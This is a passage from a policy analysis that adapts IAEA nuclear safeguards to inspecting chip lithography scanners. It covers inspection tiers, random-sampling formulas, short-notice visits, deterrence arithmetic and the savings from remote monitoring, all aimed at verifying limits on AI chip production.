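| EUV, High-NA | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |
| EUV, standard | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| Legacy, dry | 193 nm | 0.93 | 62 nm |
| Legacy, dry | 248 nm | 0.93 | 80 nm |
| Legacy stepper | 365 nm | 0.65 | about 170 nm |

The names of chip generations no longer match any real dimension, and the finest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip has a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres. A standard EUV scanner can print it in one exposure. An immersion scanner prints every second line, the fab etches those lines into the wafer, and the scanner then prints the lines in between. Two exposures bring the half-pitch down from 43 nanometres to about 21, and four bring it down to about 11. Each exposure must line up with the last to within a few nanometres, or neighbouring lines touch and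 the chip fails. Engineers call this accuracy overlay.

Fabs can also coat the sides of the first set of lines with a thin film and use the film as the pattern. This takes fewer exposures but more etching and deposition, so an inspector who relied only on exposure logs could underestimate such a fab.

According to the American Enterprise Institute, a dozen or so layers of a 7-nanometre chip need two to four exposures each on an immersion scanner. The institute estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced chips, sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV scanners and is now developing a 5-nanometre process. According to the institute, that process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, and as few as 20 percent of the chips work. Both figures come from a March 2025 news report,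 and SMIC may have improved since.

If the extra cost is per wafer, and we assume 60 percent of TSMC's chips work, each working Chinese chip costs more than four times as much as one of TSMC's. Few commercial buyers would pay that, but a government that can't buy the chips abroad might.

In April 2026 the institute judged that China's immersion fleet could almost certainly print Huawei's target of 1.6 million logic chips for the year, and a rough calculation supports this. If each wafer holds 60 large chips and 20 percent of them work, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers. At 116 exposures per wafer (80 steps plus 36 repeats), they would take 15.5 million exposures. An immersion scanner can make about 1.8 million exposures a year, so nine scanners would be enough. Chinese companies bought about 90 in 2024.

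Other factors must therefore be limiting production. The institute names memory chips and chip packaging as China's other two bottlenecks. It also puts China's capacity at only 1 to 2 percent of the American-led chip industry's, and reports that most of the 800,000 AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025 came from a stock of TSMC-made wafers. The institute wants tighter export controls, which gives it a reason to stress what China could make. But potential output matters more to an inspectorate than last year's shipments.

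### A deadline for each class

The closest equivalent to the IAEA's bomb-making times is the time one scanner needs to expose enough wafers for a serious violation, which Baker set at 10,000 chips. The table assumes 60 chips per wafer, of which 60 percent work if made with EUV and 20 percent if made with immersion.

| Class | Working AI chips per scanner per day | Time to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
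| EUV | 5,400 | 2 days |
| Immersion DUV | 520–1,250 | 8–19 days |
| Legacy | None on its own | – |

An immersion scanner takes 19 days if it prints all 116 exposures, or eight if it prints only the 48 on the critical layers and other machines print the rest. The EUV figure also assumes that other scanners print the coarser layers. Wafers spend weeks more in the fab before they are finished, which gives inspectors some extra time.

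By the IAEA's logic, both EUV and immersion scanners would get a one-month deadline. The short times apply to a cheat who prints forbidden chips on a scanner without moving it. A cheat who removed the scanner would need longer, because moving one is slow.

Frequent checks are easy to justify for EUV scanners because only about 330 exist, at some 25 sites, and each can produce more AI chips than any other machine. They may be less necessary, though, because these are also the hardest scanners to steal, and ASML would probably notice if a customer's machine disappeared. Inspectors should therefore spend most of their time at these sites checking how the fab uses the scanners.

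Immersion scanners are the difficult case. Many of the roughly 1,800 machines print ordinary chips, and monthly visits would burden fabs that have never made an AI chip. But a fab can switch an immersion scanner from phone processors to AI chips by changing the masks and settings, and a camera would probably miss the change. China's route to advanced chips also depends on these machines. If inspectors came every three months, one misused scanner could expose enough wafers for 47,000 to 110,000 working chips between visits.

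Most legacy scanners need only light checks because they can't print the critical layers of an advanced chip. The newest ones are an exception. By the formula above, a dry 193-nanometre scanner could reach about 16 nanometres with four exposures. Older machines can't align the exposures precisely enough for this, but ASML now builds some dry scanners on the same platform as its immersion machines. An agency should assign scanners to tiers by measured performance. The American Enterprise Institute recommends the same for export controls, based on wavelength, aperture, overlay and immersion capability rather than the buyer's declared use.

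### Three gradings compared

The gradings below keep the baseline's four person-days per visit and 1.5 per full check of a scanner.

| | Strict | Deadline-based | Advanced machines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to 25 sites with EUV | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly |
| Visits to 75 sites with immersion but no EUV | Monthly | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Visits to 200 legacy-only sites | Yearly | Yearly | None |
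| Full checks of each EUV scanner | 4 a year | 4 a year | 4 a year |
| Full checks of each immersion scanner | 2 a year | 1 a year | 1 a year |
| Full checks of legacy scanners | One in ten each year | One in ten each year | None |

The next table gives the person-days a year for each class of scanner. It counts visits to a site under the most advanced class there. The 10,000 machines are 330 EUV, 1,800 immersion and 7,870 legacy scanners.

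| Class | Baseline | Strict | Deadline-based | Advanced machines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 1,695 (6%) | 3,180 (22%) | 3,180 (35%) | 3,180 (45%) |
| Immersion DUV | 6,300 (21%) | 9,000 (64%) | 3,900 (43%) | 3,900 (55%) |
| Legacy | 21,405 (73%) | 1,980 (14%) | 1,980 (22%) | 0 |
| Total | 29,400 | 14,160 | 9,060 | 7,080 |
| Yearly cost | €600–720 million | €290–350 million | €185–220 million | €145–175 million |

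The deadline-based total is only slightly more than the IAEA's current inspection effort worldwide. Nearly all the savings come from legacy scanners, which account for almost three-quarters of the baseline effort. Ending the light checks of these machines would save another 1,980 person-days, or €40–49 million, a year. The saving is not worth it, because the yearly visit is the agency's main chance of finding an advanced scanner hidden in an old fab.

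An older fab needs about 20 scanners. If that many legacy scanners had false entries in the register, a random check of one legacy scanner in ten would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them.

The choice between the strict and deadline-based gradings is mostly political. They differ by 5,100 person-days a year, all of it on immersion scanners, and Chinese companies have bought most of the recent ones. American negotiators would probably insist on monthly visits, and China could complain that inspectors were singling out its fabs. The IAEA's model agreement lets a state ask for consultations if it thinks the agency is concentrating unduly on particular facilities. Monthly visits are the better starting point between rivals, since quarterly visits leave so much room for undeclared production.

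### Ways around a tier

Legacy scanners can print an advanced chip's coarse layers, so a cheating state with spare ones could raise a hidden immersion scanner's output from 43 wafers a day to as many as about 104. It would still need the immersion scanner, which can print the coarse layers itself, because legacy scanners can't print the fine ones. With roughly 8,000 legacy scanners in the world, a determined state would find some spare capacity however often inspectors came. Tracking every immersion scanner therefore does more to limit output than checking the legacy fleet closely.

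Resale could move a machine from a closely watched site to a lightly watched one. The IAEA's rules on nuclear shipments offer a model for handling this. A state must tell the agency about any export of more than one effective kilogram, normally at least two weeks before the operator packs it. Smaller shipments to the same country must also be reported if they add up to more than that within three months. Inspectors can then examine and seal the material before it leaves.

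A similar rule for scanners would count shipments of lenses, wafer stages and light sources together, so that a seller couldn't avoid it by sending a machine in parts. If 50 EUV and immersion scanners changed hands each year, and two inspectors spent one day at the origin and one at the destination of each, the checks would take 200 person-days a year. Checking 300 sales of all types would take 1,200 person-days.

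Upgrades are harder to police. The American Enterprise Institute reports that Chinese fabs bought immersion scanners legally and then upgraded them to make better chips. It also says SMIC has tested a Chinese-built immersion scanner, designed for 28-nanometre chips, on 7-nanometre production. In December 2024 the United States restricted licences for software that enables such uses, but Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools.

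An agency could respond by classifying each model by the best performance it could reach with any known upgrade. If that moved 500 legacy scanners and 30 legacy-only sites into the immersion tier, the deadline-based total would rise by about 1,000 person-days, or 11 percent. Fabs would also have to announce upgrades in advance, as states must for relevant changes to a nuclear plant.

Another reason Chinese-built machines need closer attention is that no foreign maker holds their sales and service records. The IAEA's model agreement lists a state's dependence on foreign supplies as one factor in how intensively to inspect that state.

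The strongest objection to light tiers is that exempt sites make good hiding places. The IAEA had this problem with its small quantities protocol. The original 1974 text suspended the requirement for a state to submit a first report of its nuclear material, along with the inspections that could have checked the report. The IAEA therefore could not verify that a state qualified, according to *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (2022), a paper from the Vienna research centre VCDNP. In 2005 the agency's board tightened the terms. The IAEA says states with a protocol must now submit a first report, give notice once they decide to build a nuclear facility and permit inspections. The board also closed the protocol to any state with an existing or planned facility.

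The same conditions would suit a lightly inspected fab. It would list every scanner, announce any plan to install an immersion machine, and admit inspectors on request. It would no longer qualify for lighter inspection once an immersion machine arrived.

An EUV scanner would be difficult to hide in an old fab because it draws about a megawatt of power and needs a specially prepared building. An immersion scanner is a more realistic worry, since it looks much like a dry scanner built on the same platform. If it were hidden for a full year between visits, it could expose wafers for about 190,000 working AI chips. But the fab would also need the etching and deposition machines of an advanced production line, and their makers' sales records might reveal it.

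The IAEA also plans for the possibility that a state will borrow material from another plant during an inspection or substitute dummies for missing material. Borrowing a scanner for two days is impractical because moving one takes weeks. Putting a false nameplate on an older machine is easier, and the full checks are meant to catch that.

### Memory fabs, research lines and small fabs

Lighter checks at memory fabs would save too little to justify a separate rule. If 10 of the 25 EUV sites made only memory and received quarterly visits, the agency would save 320 person-days a year, less than 4 percent of the deadline-based total. AI chips also depend on high-bandwidth memory, and the three largest memory makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, all use EUV scanners. A memory fab would need different masks and process steps to make processors, which would slow a cheat down, but a scanner taken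 from it would work just as well elsewhere.

Research lines process few wafers, but they often have the newest machines. At 60 chips per wafer, with 20 percent of them working, a line running 1,000 wafers a month would make 12,000 AI chips a month. To stay below 10,000 a year, it would have to run fewer than 70 wafers a month, or about 23 if 60 percent of the chips worked, as assumed for EUV. Few development lines could work within those limits, so an exemption for research would either be too strict to help the labs or loose enough to leave a large gap in inspections.

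Small legacy fabs are the best candidates for lighter inspection. Inspecting them less also makes the budget much less sensitive to the number of sites, which is uncertain. If there were 600 sites instead of 300, and all the extra ones were small legacy fabs, the deadline-based total would rise by 13 percent, to about 10,260 person-days, while the baseline total would rise by 49 percent.

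## Can random, short-notice visits cover thousands of scanners?

Random, short-notice visits can cover thousands of scanners if inspectors go to every fab that has advanced scanners and use random sampling only to choose which machines to examine closely. This would take about 8,300 person-days a year, 28 percent of the baseline. Sampling finds large violations with little inspection effort, but it is a poor way to find a single missing or falsified machine.

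### How many machines to check

Suppose a register lists N scanners, d of them have false entries, and inspectors check n scanners chosen at random. Each false entry has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them stay out is about (1 − n/N)^d. If the compute agency accepts a chance β of missing them all, it can set the two equal and solve for n:

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

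The IAEA uses this formula for nuclear material and rounds the answer up. The formula is exact for one false entry and gives a slightly larger sample than necessary for more, because each false entry the sample misses makes it a little more likely that the sample includes the next one.

The table applies the formula to 2,000 machines, close to the world's total of EUV and immersion scanners. The three detection chances are those the IAEA calls low, medium and high.

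| Scanners with false entries | Checks for a 20% chance of finding at least one | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 88 | 259 | 739 |
| 20 | 23 | 69 | 218 |
| 50 | 9 | 28 | 91 |

If only one entry is false, the chance of finding it equals the share of machines inspectors check. With 50 false entries, they need to find only one, so each check is more likely to succeed. The size of the fleet matters much less than the share of entries that are false. If 1 percent are false, a 90 percent chance of finding at least one takes 218 checks in a fleet of 2,000 and 228 in a fleet of 10,000.

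The IAEA calculates d by dividing the amount of material it wants to protect by the average amount in each item. The same method works for scanners. If governments worried only about a million undeclared AI chips a year, a cheat would need three to six immersion scanners, each making the 520 to 1,250 working chips a day estimated earlier. Inspectors would have to check between a third and a half of the fleet to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. A single EUV scanner could make almost two million chips a year, so d is 1 and sampling would save little.

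The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a false machine when they examine it. If they do so only four times in five, the number of checks needed rises from 739 to 923, and even checking every machine once would not give a 90 percent chance of finding a lone violator. At the 1 percent false-alarm rate that the IAEA gives as an example, 739 checks would also lead to about seven investigations of honest fabs.

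### Choosing fabs instead of machines

Suppose the 2,000 scanners are at 100 sites, with 20 at each. To check a random sample of 218, inspectors would have to visit about 90 of the sites and would check two or three machines at each. They would travel nearly as much as for a full inspection. Once inside a fab, they can read every serial number in a few hours.

It therefore makes sense for inspectors to choose fabs and count every machine at each one. In the formula, N becomes the number of sites and d the number of sites in violation. If 20 scanners are missing from 20 different fabs, inspectors need to visit 11 of the 100 sites for a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation, but if all 20 are missing from one fab, they need to visit 90. A government planning to cheat would concentrate its violations, so an agency can't safely skip advanced sites.

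Detailed checks are easier to sample. The IAEA samples fuel assemblies stored in baskets in a similar way, choosing the baskets and then the assemblies inside them. If five of a fab's 50 scanners have false nameplates and inspectors examine ten scanners closely, they have about a two-thirds chance of picking at least one of the five.

Visiting several fabs on one trip lowers the cost of each person-day of inspection. Two inspectors who fly to East Asia for a two-day visit, with two more days of travel, use eight calendar days in the field for four person-days of inspection. If they visit three fabs for two days each on the same trip, they use 16 calendar days for 12 person-days. At the IAEA's full cost of about €12,200 per calendar day, the cost of a person-day falls from €24,500 to €16,300. The actual saving would be smaller, because the full cost includes laboratories and headquarters,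 which cost much the same however inspectors travel.

If inspectors visit the fabs in a chip-making district one after another, the first visit alerts the rest. The agency could avoid this by sending several teams on the same morning. The IAEA already inspects plants simultaneously to catch those that lend each other material.

### How the IAEA does it

A short-notice random inspection takes place on a random date, with less warning than the rules normally require. Under the model agreement, the IAEA gives a week's notice of most routine inspections, and at least 24 hours for plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. Short-notice inspections typically come with less than 48 or 24 hours' warning, according to the IAEA (2014), and the agency can send inspectors to some plants with no warning.

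Inspectors see only what is in the plant that day, so they need a reason to draw conclusions about the rest of the year. Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, set three conditions:

- Every item must be available for selection at some point.
- The operator must declare each item before knowing which ones inspectors will check.
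- The operator must not be able to alter an item after learning that inspectors have chosen it.

To meet the first condition, the operator holds each item for an agreed time after declaring it, normally one to three working days. The IAEA meets the second with a "mailbox", a sealed computer or secure data link that records declarations the operator cannot change later.

Fishbone and colleagues tested random, short-notice visits at a Westinghouse fuel factory in Columbia, South Carolina. Between March and August 1993, IAEA inspectors arrived unannounced eight times and stayed for two or three days. The factory made daily declarations covering about 1,000 fuel assemblies, and on a typical visit about 24 of the 160 assemblies in stock were still within their planned holding time. Inspectors measured no more than about five of these. They took about three hours to identify which assemblies to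 verify.

The holding times were the weak point. The planned minimum was seven days until June and four days after that, but the factory had orders to fill and packed about 20 percent of its assemblies within four days and about 40 percent within seven. The test showed that the procedure worked in a busy commercial plant, but because nobody was cheating, it did not measure how often inspectors would catch a cheat.

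The effect on inspection effort depends on what the random visits replace. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) proposes one stocktaking and 14 random three-day visits a year for an enrichment plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. The IAEA was visiting such plants up to 17 to 21 times a year. The scheme would also cut the time the operator had to hold cylinders from 30 days to 14.

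If two inspectors made each of the 14 visits, the visits would take 84 person-days. The monthly and interim checks in Fishbone and Sanborn's breakdown take 54 person-days, and six to ten separate unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls would add 12 to 20. The random scheme would therefore take about 10 to 18 more person-days, which fits Boyer and colleagues' judgement that it needed "not much more inspection effort". Inspectors would make fewer trips to the plant and check much more effectively for undeclared production.

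Other evidence is more favourable. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* says that random inspections with a mailbox can meet the same requirements with fewer inspection days. The largest savings came where inspectors had stayed on site continuously. Inspectors used to watch every transfer of spent fuel from reactors into dry storage, and they might wait for days or weeks if a crane broke. The IAEA says that unannounced visits, together with cameras and a mailbox, saved considerable effort there, but it gives no figures.

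### How often inspectors need to come

A missing scanner stays missing, but a fab can misuse a scanner for a week and then go back to normal. Boyer and colleagues give a formula for violations of limited length:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − T ÷ T₀)^r

Here T is the number of days on which inspectors could see the violation, T₀ is the number of days on which the operator might commit it, and r is the number of random visits. In their example, an operator secretly uses a fifth of the plant and needs 19 days to make 75 kilograms of undeclared uranium-235. They assume that the operator would not cheat during the two-week stocktaking, so T₀ is 351. Thirteen random visits give a 50 percent chance of catching the operator.

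The three to six random visits a year that Durst and colleagues describe would have only a 15 to 28 percent chance of catching the cheating on their own. A 90 percent chance would take 42 visits. Slower cheating is easier to catch because the undeclared cylinders stay attached for longer.

The number of random visits a fab needs depends on how long evidence of misuse lasts. The table shows how many visits a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching misuse on a scale that would produce 10,000 working AI chips. The last column assumes that the wafers stay in the fab for 60 days after exposure and that inspectors recognise them.

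| Misuse | If the evidence vanishes at once | If the wafers remain for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner, 2 days | 420 | 13 |
| Immersion scanner, 8 days | 104 | 12 |
| Immersion scanner, 19 days | 44 | 10 |

Visits about once a month would therefore be enough, but only if inspectors can find and identify half-finished wafers. If they recognise the wafers only half the time, 12 visits have a 66 to 75 percent chance of success. An exposure log that the fab can't alter would help much more than extra visits, because it would preserve the evidence until the next visit.

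The IAEA has a comparable advantage at enrichment plants. Since 1996 its inspectors have wiped surfaces there for traces of uranium, which can reveal higher enrichment than the plant has declared. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Uranium Enrichment Safeguards* (2017) describes the use of these swipe samples alongside random inspections and unannounced access.

### When unpredictability deters

Researchers such as Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty study verification as an inspection game, in which inspectors choose when to look and a state chooses whether and when to cheat. In a simple version, the state gains G if it cheats successfully, loses L if inspectors catch it, and gains nothing by complying. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is a bad bet when:

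p > G ÷ (G + L)

If the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected, inspectors need a detection chance above 50 percent to deter cheating. That threshold falls to 10 percent if the penalty is nine times the gain, and rises to 90 percent if the gain is nine times the penalty.

Suppose a fab plans 19 days of misuse that leaves no trace, and inspectors visit four times a year. If the fab knows the dates, it can cheat between visits without being detected. Four visits on random dates have a 19 percent chance of catching it, which deters a government that would lose at least 4.2 times as much if caught as it hoped to gain. Twelve random visits raise the chance to 47 percent, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. Inspectors must also make the risk of detection equal in every period, or the fab will cheat when the risk is lowest.

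Random timing helps less in detecting a missing scanner. With fixed quarterly visits, a fab that removes a machine the day after one visit has three months before the next. If inspectors make the same number of visits on purely random dates, the average wait is still three months, but there is a 37 percent chance of a longer wait and a 14 percent chance of one over six months. A sensible compromise is one visit on a random day in each period, plus a few extra visits at any time.

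The game implies that an agency should publish how many visits it makes but keep the dates secret, since a state can't be deterred by a risk it doesn't know about. It also implies that inspectors should put more effort where cheating is worth more, which supports the lighter treatment of legacy fabs. But deterrence depends on L, the penalty for being caught, and other governments set it. Inspectors on a surprise visit to Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023 found modifications that Iran should have reported, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023), but finding a violation doesn't guarantee a penalty.

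### How a state can see inspectors coming

If inspectors need a new visa for every trip, each application gives advance warning of a visit. Long-term, multiple-entry visas would solve that problem, but border officials would still know when an inspector lands. It would be better to base inspectors permanently in each large chip-making country, so that their presence reveals nothing about the next visit.

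A state can also make the choice of inspectors predictable. Under the IAEA's model agreement, each inspector needs the government's approval to work in the country, though the agency's board may take up repeated refusals. If a country accepts only a few inspectors, it can track them all.

The IAEA says that some states' laws require an official to be present at every inspection, which makes surprise difficult if the official works far from the plant. Several states have changed their laws, and elsewhere a representative at the plant can stand in until the official arrives. The IAEA recommends trial visits before the real ones begin, so that guards at the gate know whom to call.

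Inspectors would also need time to get from the gate to the scanner, including time to enter the cleanroom. Even a day's notice would do little harm to a check that the scanners are present, but a fab could take prohibited wafers off a scanner in minutes. Boyer and colleagues faced the same problem with undeclared cylinders and proposed cameras that the IAEA would switch on when it announced an inspection. In a fab, the scanner's log could be copied to a sealed recorder when the inspection is announced.

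Quotas also make visits predictable. If an agreement allows four visits a year and inspectors have made all four by August, the fab's operator knows there won't be another until January. An agency can avoid this by drawing lots for each site every day, so that past visits don't help predict the next one. A site that averages four visits a year would then have a 2 percent chance of getting none in a given year. The yearly total for 100 such sites would usually be within about 40 visits of the expected 400, so the budget would be fairly stable.

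None of this helps if the state closes the gate, as Iran did in 2025.

### The sampled total

The table compares the baseline with two sampling regimes. Like the baseline, both use four person-days per visit and 1.5 person-days per full check. Inspectors count every scanner on each visit.

The regime that treats all fabs alike makes four random visits to every site and samples enough scanners for a 90 percent chance of finding one of 20 false machines among 10,000. The graded regime fully checks each EUV scanner once a year, samples enough immersion scanners for a 90 percent chance of finding one of five false machines, and checks one legacy scanner in ten.

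| | Baseline | Sampled, all fabs alike | Sampled and graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly visits to each of 100 advanced sites | 12, scheduled | 4, random | 12, random |
| Yearly visits to each of 200 legacy-only sites | 12, scheduled | 4, random | 1, random |
| Full checks a year | 10,000 | 1,088 | 1,782 |
| Person-days on visits | 14,400 | 4,800 | 5,600 |
| Person-days on full checks | 15,000 | 1,632 | 2,673 |
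| Total person-days | 29,400 | 6,432 | 8,273 |
| Yearly cost | €600–720 million | €130–160 million | €170–200 million |

The graded regime is worth the extra 1,800 person-days. Four random visits would have a 62 percent chance of catching 19 days of misuse at an immersion site, even if the wafers remain for 60 days, while 12 visits would have a 95 percent chance. The smaller regime would also examine only one EUV scanner in nine each year.

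Most of the saving comes from doing fewer full checks. Under the strict grading described earlier, inspectors would make the same number of visits to each kind of site but examine every EUV and immersion scanner several times a year, which would take 14,160 person-days. Sampling removes about 5,900 of those. If governments insisted on one full check of every immersion scanner each year, the total would rise to about 10,000 person-days.

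At the IAEA's rate of 25 to 40 person-days per inspector, the graded regime would need between 210 and 330 inspectors, about as many as the IAEA has in the field. The 1,400 visits a year would occupy an average of 11 two-person teams each working day, but because the dates are random, the number would sometimes reach about 18. Inspectors could leave full checks for quiet days, since delaying them by a week does no harm.

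## How much inspection has remote monitoring saved at nuclear sites?

The IAEA estimates that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, which is 3 or 4 percent of the agency's present yearly total. Integrated safeguards, the lighter routine for countries with a good record, have probably saved more. This evidence supports an estimated saving of 5 to 20 percent on the baseline for scanners.

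### What the IAEA leaves on site

Cameras, seals and radiation detectors record what happens at a nuclear plant between inspections. In 1998 the IAEA began connecting some of this equipment to its headquarters in Vienna, and it now also collects data at regional offices. By 2022 it was receiving more than 1,790 data streams from 159 facilities in 32 states, or about 11 per facility. The IAEA counted 165 remotely monitored facilities in 2023.

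| | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities monitored remotely | 137 | 159 | 165 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,563 | 1,414 | 1,376 |
| Verifications in the field | 3,011 | 2,975 | 3,136 |
| Calendar days in the field | 13,612 | 14,066 | 14,302 |

Between 2018 and 2023, the number of remotely monitored facilities grew by 20 percent and the number of sites under safeguards grew by 4 percent. Field days grew by 5 percent, so inspectors spent about as much time in the field per site in 2023 as in 2018.

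Remote monitoring saves work most directly because inspectors no longer have to visit a plant just to collect data. According to the IAEA, headquarters can also see early when a camera or detector is failing, and can check remotely which of its devices are still in place. If a camera and a radiation detector show that nothing left a store, inspectors have less to remeasure on their next visit. By the end of 2024 the agency had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four states. They detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask of spent fuel.

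Larger savings may be possible at enrichment plants, where checks on cylinders take 44 of the typical 79 person-days a year. Goldston and colleagues describe a set of instruments that could let cylinders leave without an inspector present. Monitors on the pipes would measure the gas's enrichment, scales would track its weight, and a separate station would measure each cylinder. The scales would belong to the operator, so the agency could not fully rely on them. By mid-2025 the United States had given the IAEA an unattended station for measuring cylinders.

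### The savings on record

The IAEA itself estimates that remote monitoring saved 277 person-days of inspection. At today's full cost, that much inspection would be worth €5.7 million to €6.8 million a year. The agency has since connected more equipment, so the saving may now be larger.

Integrated safeguards save time by reducing how often inspectors must visit. The standard three-month deadline for spent fuel means quarterly visits to power reactors, but integrated safeguards can extend the deadline to a year. Cooley and colleagues estimated in 2022 that ending the quarterly visits had saved "several hundred days of inspection" at light-water reactors, the most common type. That is plausible, because if one inspector had made each visit, dropping three visits a year at 150 reactors would save 450 person-days.

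When integrated safeguards were new, Xerri and Nackaerts (2004) estimated the savings at about 5 percent of all inspection effort, and about 20 percent of the effort at reactors and at factories that make low-enriched fuel. Five percent of the IAEA's present effort is 350 to 420 person-days, which is consistent with the later estimate for reactors.

### The 2024 regression study

A study published in 2024 was the first to test these savings statistically. It used the IAEA's published figures for 1980 to 2022 and a method called linear regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes with each of several others while the rest stay the same. The equation explained the agency's yearly person-days of inspection by eight things:

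- the amount of nuclear material under safeguards
- the number of nuclear facilities
- the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants
- the number of states with an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access
- the number of remote data streams
- the number of states under integrated safeguards
- voluntary contributions
- the year, to allow for steady growth over time

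Each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year. The result was highly significant, meaning that it would be very unlikely to appear by chance if there were no relationship. It held without the total number of facilities in the analysis, and integrated safeguards remained significant in a version with only three variables.

Each additional stream of remote data went with about 2.5 more person-days of inspection. Voluntary contributions had no detectable effect. Additional protocols went with more inspection and integrated safeguards with less, by about the same amount per state. The increase under additional protocols makes sense because a state usually faces several years of closer scrutiny before it qualifies for lighter checks.

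The study also ran the analysis on the number of inspections. None of the three innovations had a significant effect when the equation included all eight variables. Integrated safeguards had a significant effect, about ten fewer inspections per state, only when the equation left out the measures of workload, and that version explained little of the variation.

### How far to trust it

The result for integrated safeguards is believable in direction, because it agrees with the rule change at reactors, but not in size. In 2022 the IAEA applied integrated safeguards in 69 countries, and 176 person-days for each would total about 12,100. The agency's whole inspection effort is only 7,000 to 8,400 person-days, or about 40 per state, and many of the 69 countries have little nuclear material to inspect. Taken literally, the result for remote data is also too large, because 1,790 streams at 2.5 person-days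 each would account for about 4,500 person-days, more than half of all inspection.

Coefficients this large suggest that the regression could not separate the variables' effects. It had 43 yearly observations for eight variables, three of which were zero until the late 1990s or 2001 and then rose together. When variables rise together, small changes in the data can shift a large estimated effect from one to another. Including the year controls for a steady trend, but not for a change in trend that several variables share. The remote monitoring data are also inconsistent, because the IAEA has counted facilities, states and individual systems at different times.

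The positive sign for remote monitoring probably reflects where the IAEA installs the equipment. The agency relies on remote data at Ukraine's central store for spent fuel and plans to do so at Japan's new factory for plutonium-based fuel. Both sites add inspection work, so data streams and person-days can rise together even if each stream saves time. The study also suggests that inspectors may use the days they save for other field tasks, as one would expect with a flat budget and a fairly stable staff. In that case, remote monitoring would let the IAEA cover more sites but would not reduce total person-days.

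Person-days count only inspectors on site, so moving data review to headquarters should lower the total even if the overall work stayed the same. The move therefore can't explain the positive sign. Any fall in person-days would overstate the saving, though image-search software may offset some of the extra review.

The study therefore doesn't rule out that remote monitoring saves time. The three direct estimates use rougher methods but are more useful for a budget, because each covers specific tasks that inspectors stopped doing.

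### What equipment could replace in a fab

Equipment could do much of the work of finding scanners and detecting changes to them, but it would help much less in confirming what a machine is or what it has printed.

| Question | What equipment could do | What inspectors would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Is each scanner present? | A location sensor reports every day | Confirm that the sensor is on the right machine |
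| Has anyone moved or altered it? | Electronic seals and cameras record the time of any change | Examine the change and fit a new seal |
| Does the fab use it as declared? | The scanner sends a protected exposure log | Compare the log with unfinished wafers and purchases |
| Is it the machine the fab claims? | Very little | Check the modules and watch a test exposure |
| Are there undeclared scanners? | Cameras watch the loading docks | Walk the site |

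Some of the equipment used to monitor nuclear sites would work poorly in chip factories. A laser curtain suits a storage hall that people seldom enter, but workers in a busy cleanroom would trigger it constantly. Seals would have to go on the scanner's mountings rather than its covers, which engineers open for routine maintenance.

The exposure log is the most valuable item in the table. In the baseline, comparing the machine's logs and upgrade history takes a third of each full check, or 5,000 person-days a year. An analyst could do much of this in an office, without travel or a cleanroom visit, but this would mostly move the work rather than reduce it. The log is also only as reliable as its protection against tampering. If an agency could get the makers' service data, it could check the log against them.

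### A range for the savings

The estimated saving on the baseline's 29,400 person-days ranges from 5 to 20 percent. The low estimate is the early forecast for integrated safeguards overall, and it is close to the IAEA's figure for remote monitoring. The high estimate uses the forecast for reactors and fuel factories because reactors are the closer match for the presence check.

| | 5 percent saving | 20 percent saving |
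|---|---|---|
| Person-days saved on the baseline | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Value at the IAEA's full cost | €30–36 million | €120–144 million |
| Person-days left in the baseline | 27,930 | 23,520 |
| Person-days left in the sampled and graded regime | 7,860 | 6,620 |

The last row starts from 8,273 person-days, the total for the regime that combines random sampling with lighter treatment of legacy scanners. That regime has already dropped many of the routine checks that equipment could replace, so even a 20 percent saving may be optimistic.

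The saving could conceivably be much larger. If protected logs let inspectors visit every fab quarterly instead of monthly, the baseline would fall by 9,600 person-days, or a third. The IAEA's totals don't show a saving of that size from remote monitoring, and an agency shouldn't budget for it until trials in working fabs show that the logs are reliable.

False alarms could cancel a small saving. Goldston and colleagues say unattended instruments at enrichment plants need extraordinarily low false alarm rates, and the same applies to scanners. Suppose each of the 2,130 EUV and immersion scanners has a sensor that gives one false alarm every ten years, and two inspectors spend a day on each alarm. Checking the alarms would take about 430 person-days a year, slightly more than 5 percent of the total for the sampled and graded regime.

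At the prices assumed earlier, cameras on all the advanced scanners would cost about €12 million a year, including replacement and upkeep, and would save between €8 million and €40 million in the sampled regime. Covering all 10,000 scanners would cost about €56 million a year, so cameras on legacy machines would probably cost more than they save. The better reason to put monitoring equipment on advanced scanners is that it can reveal misuse between visits, which would be easier to hide if inspection days were cut without this equipment.

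### Could a good record earn lighter checks?

A state qualifies for integrated safeguards, which involve lighter checks, by accepting an additional protocol and satisfying the IAEA that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency has drawn that conclusion for Japan every year since 2004, according to *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2026). In 2023 it did so for 74 states. For the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could draw the conclusion only for material in selected facilities, because their agreements don't open all their nuclear activities to inspectors. The United States and China, the two main rivals over advanced chips, are among those five and have therefore never qualified for integrated safeguards.

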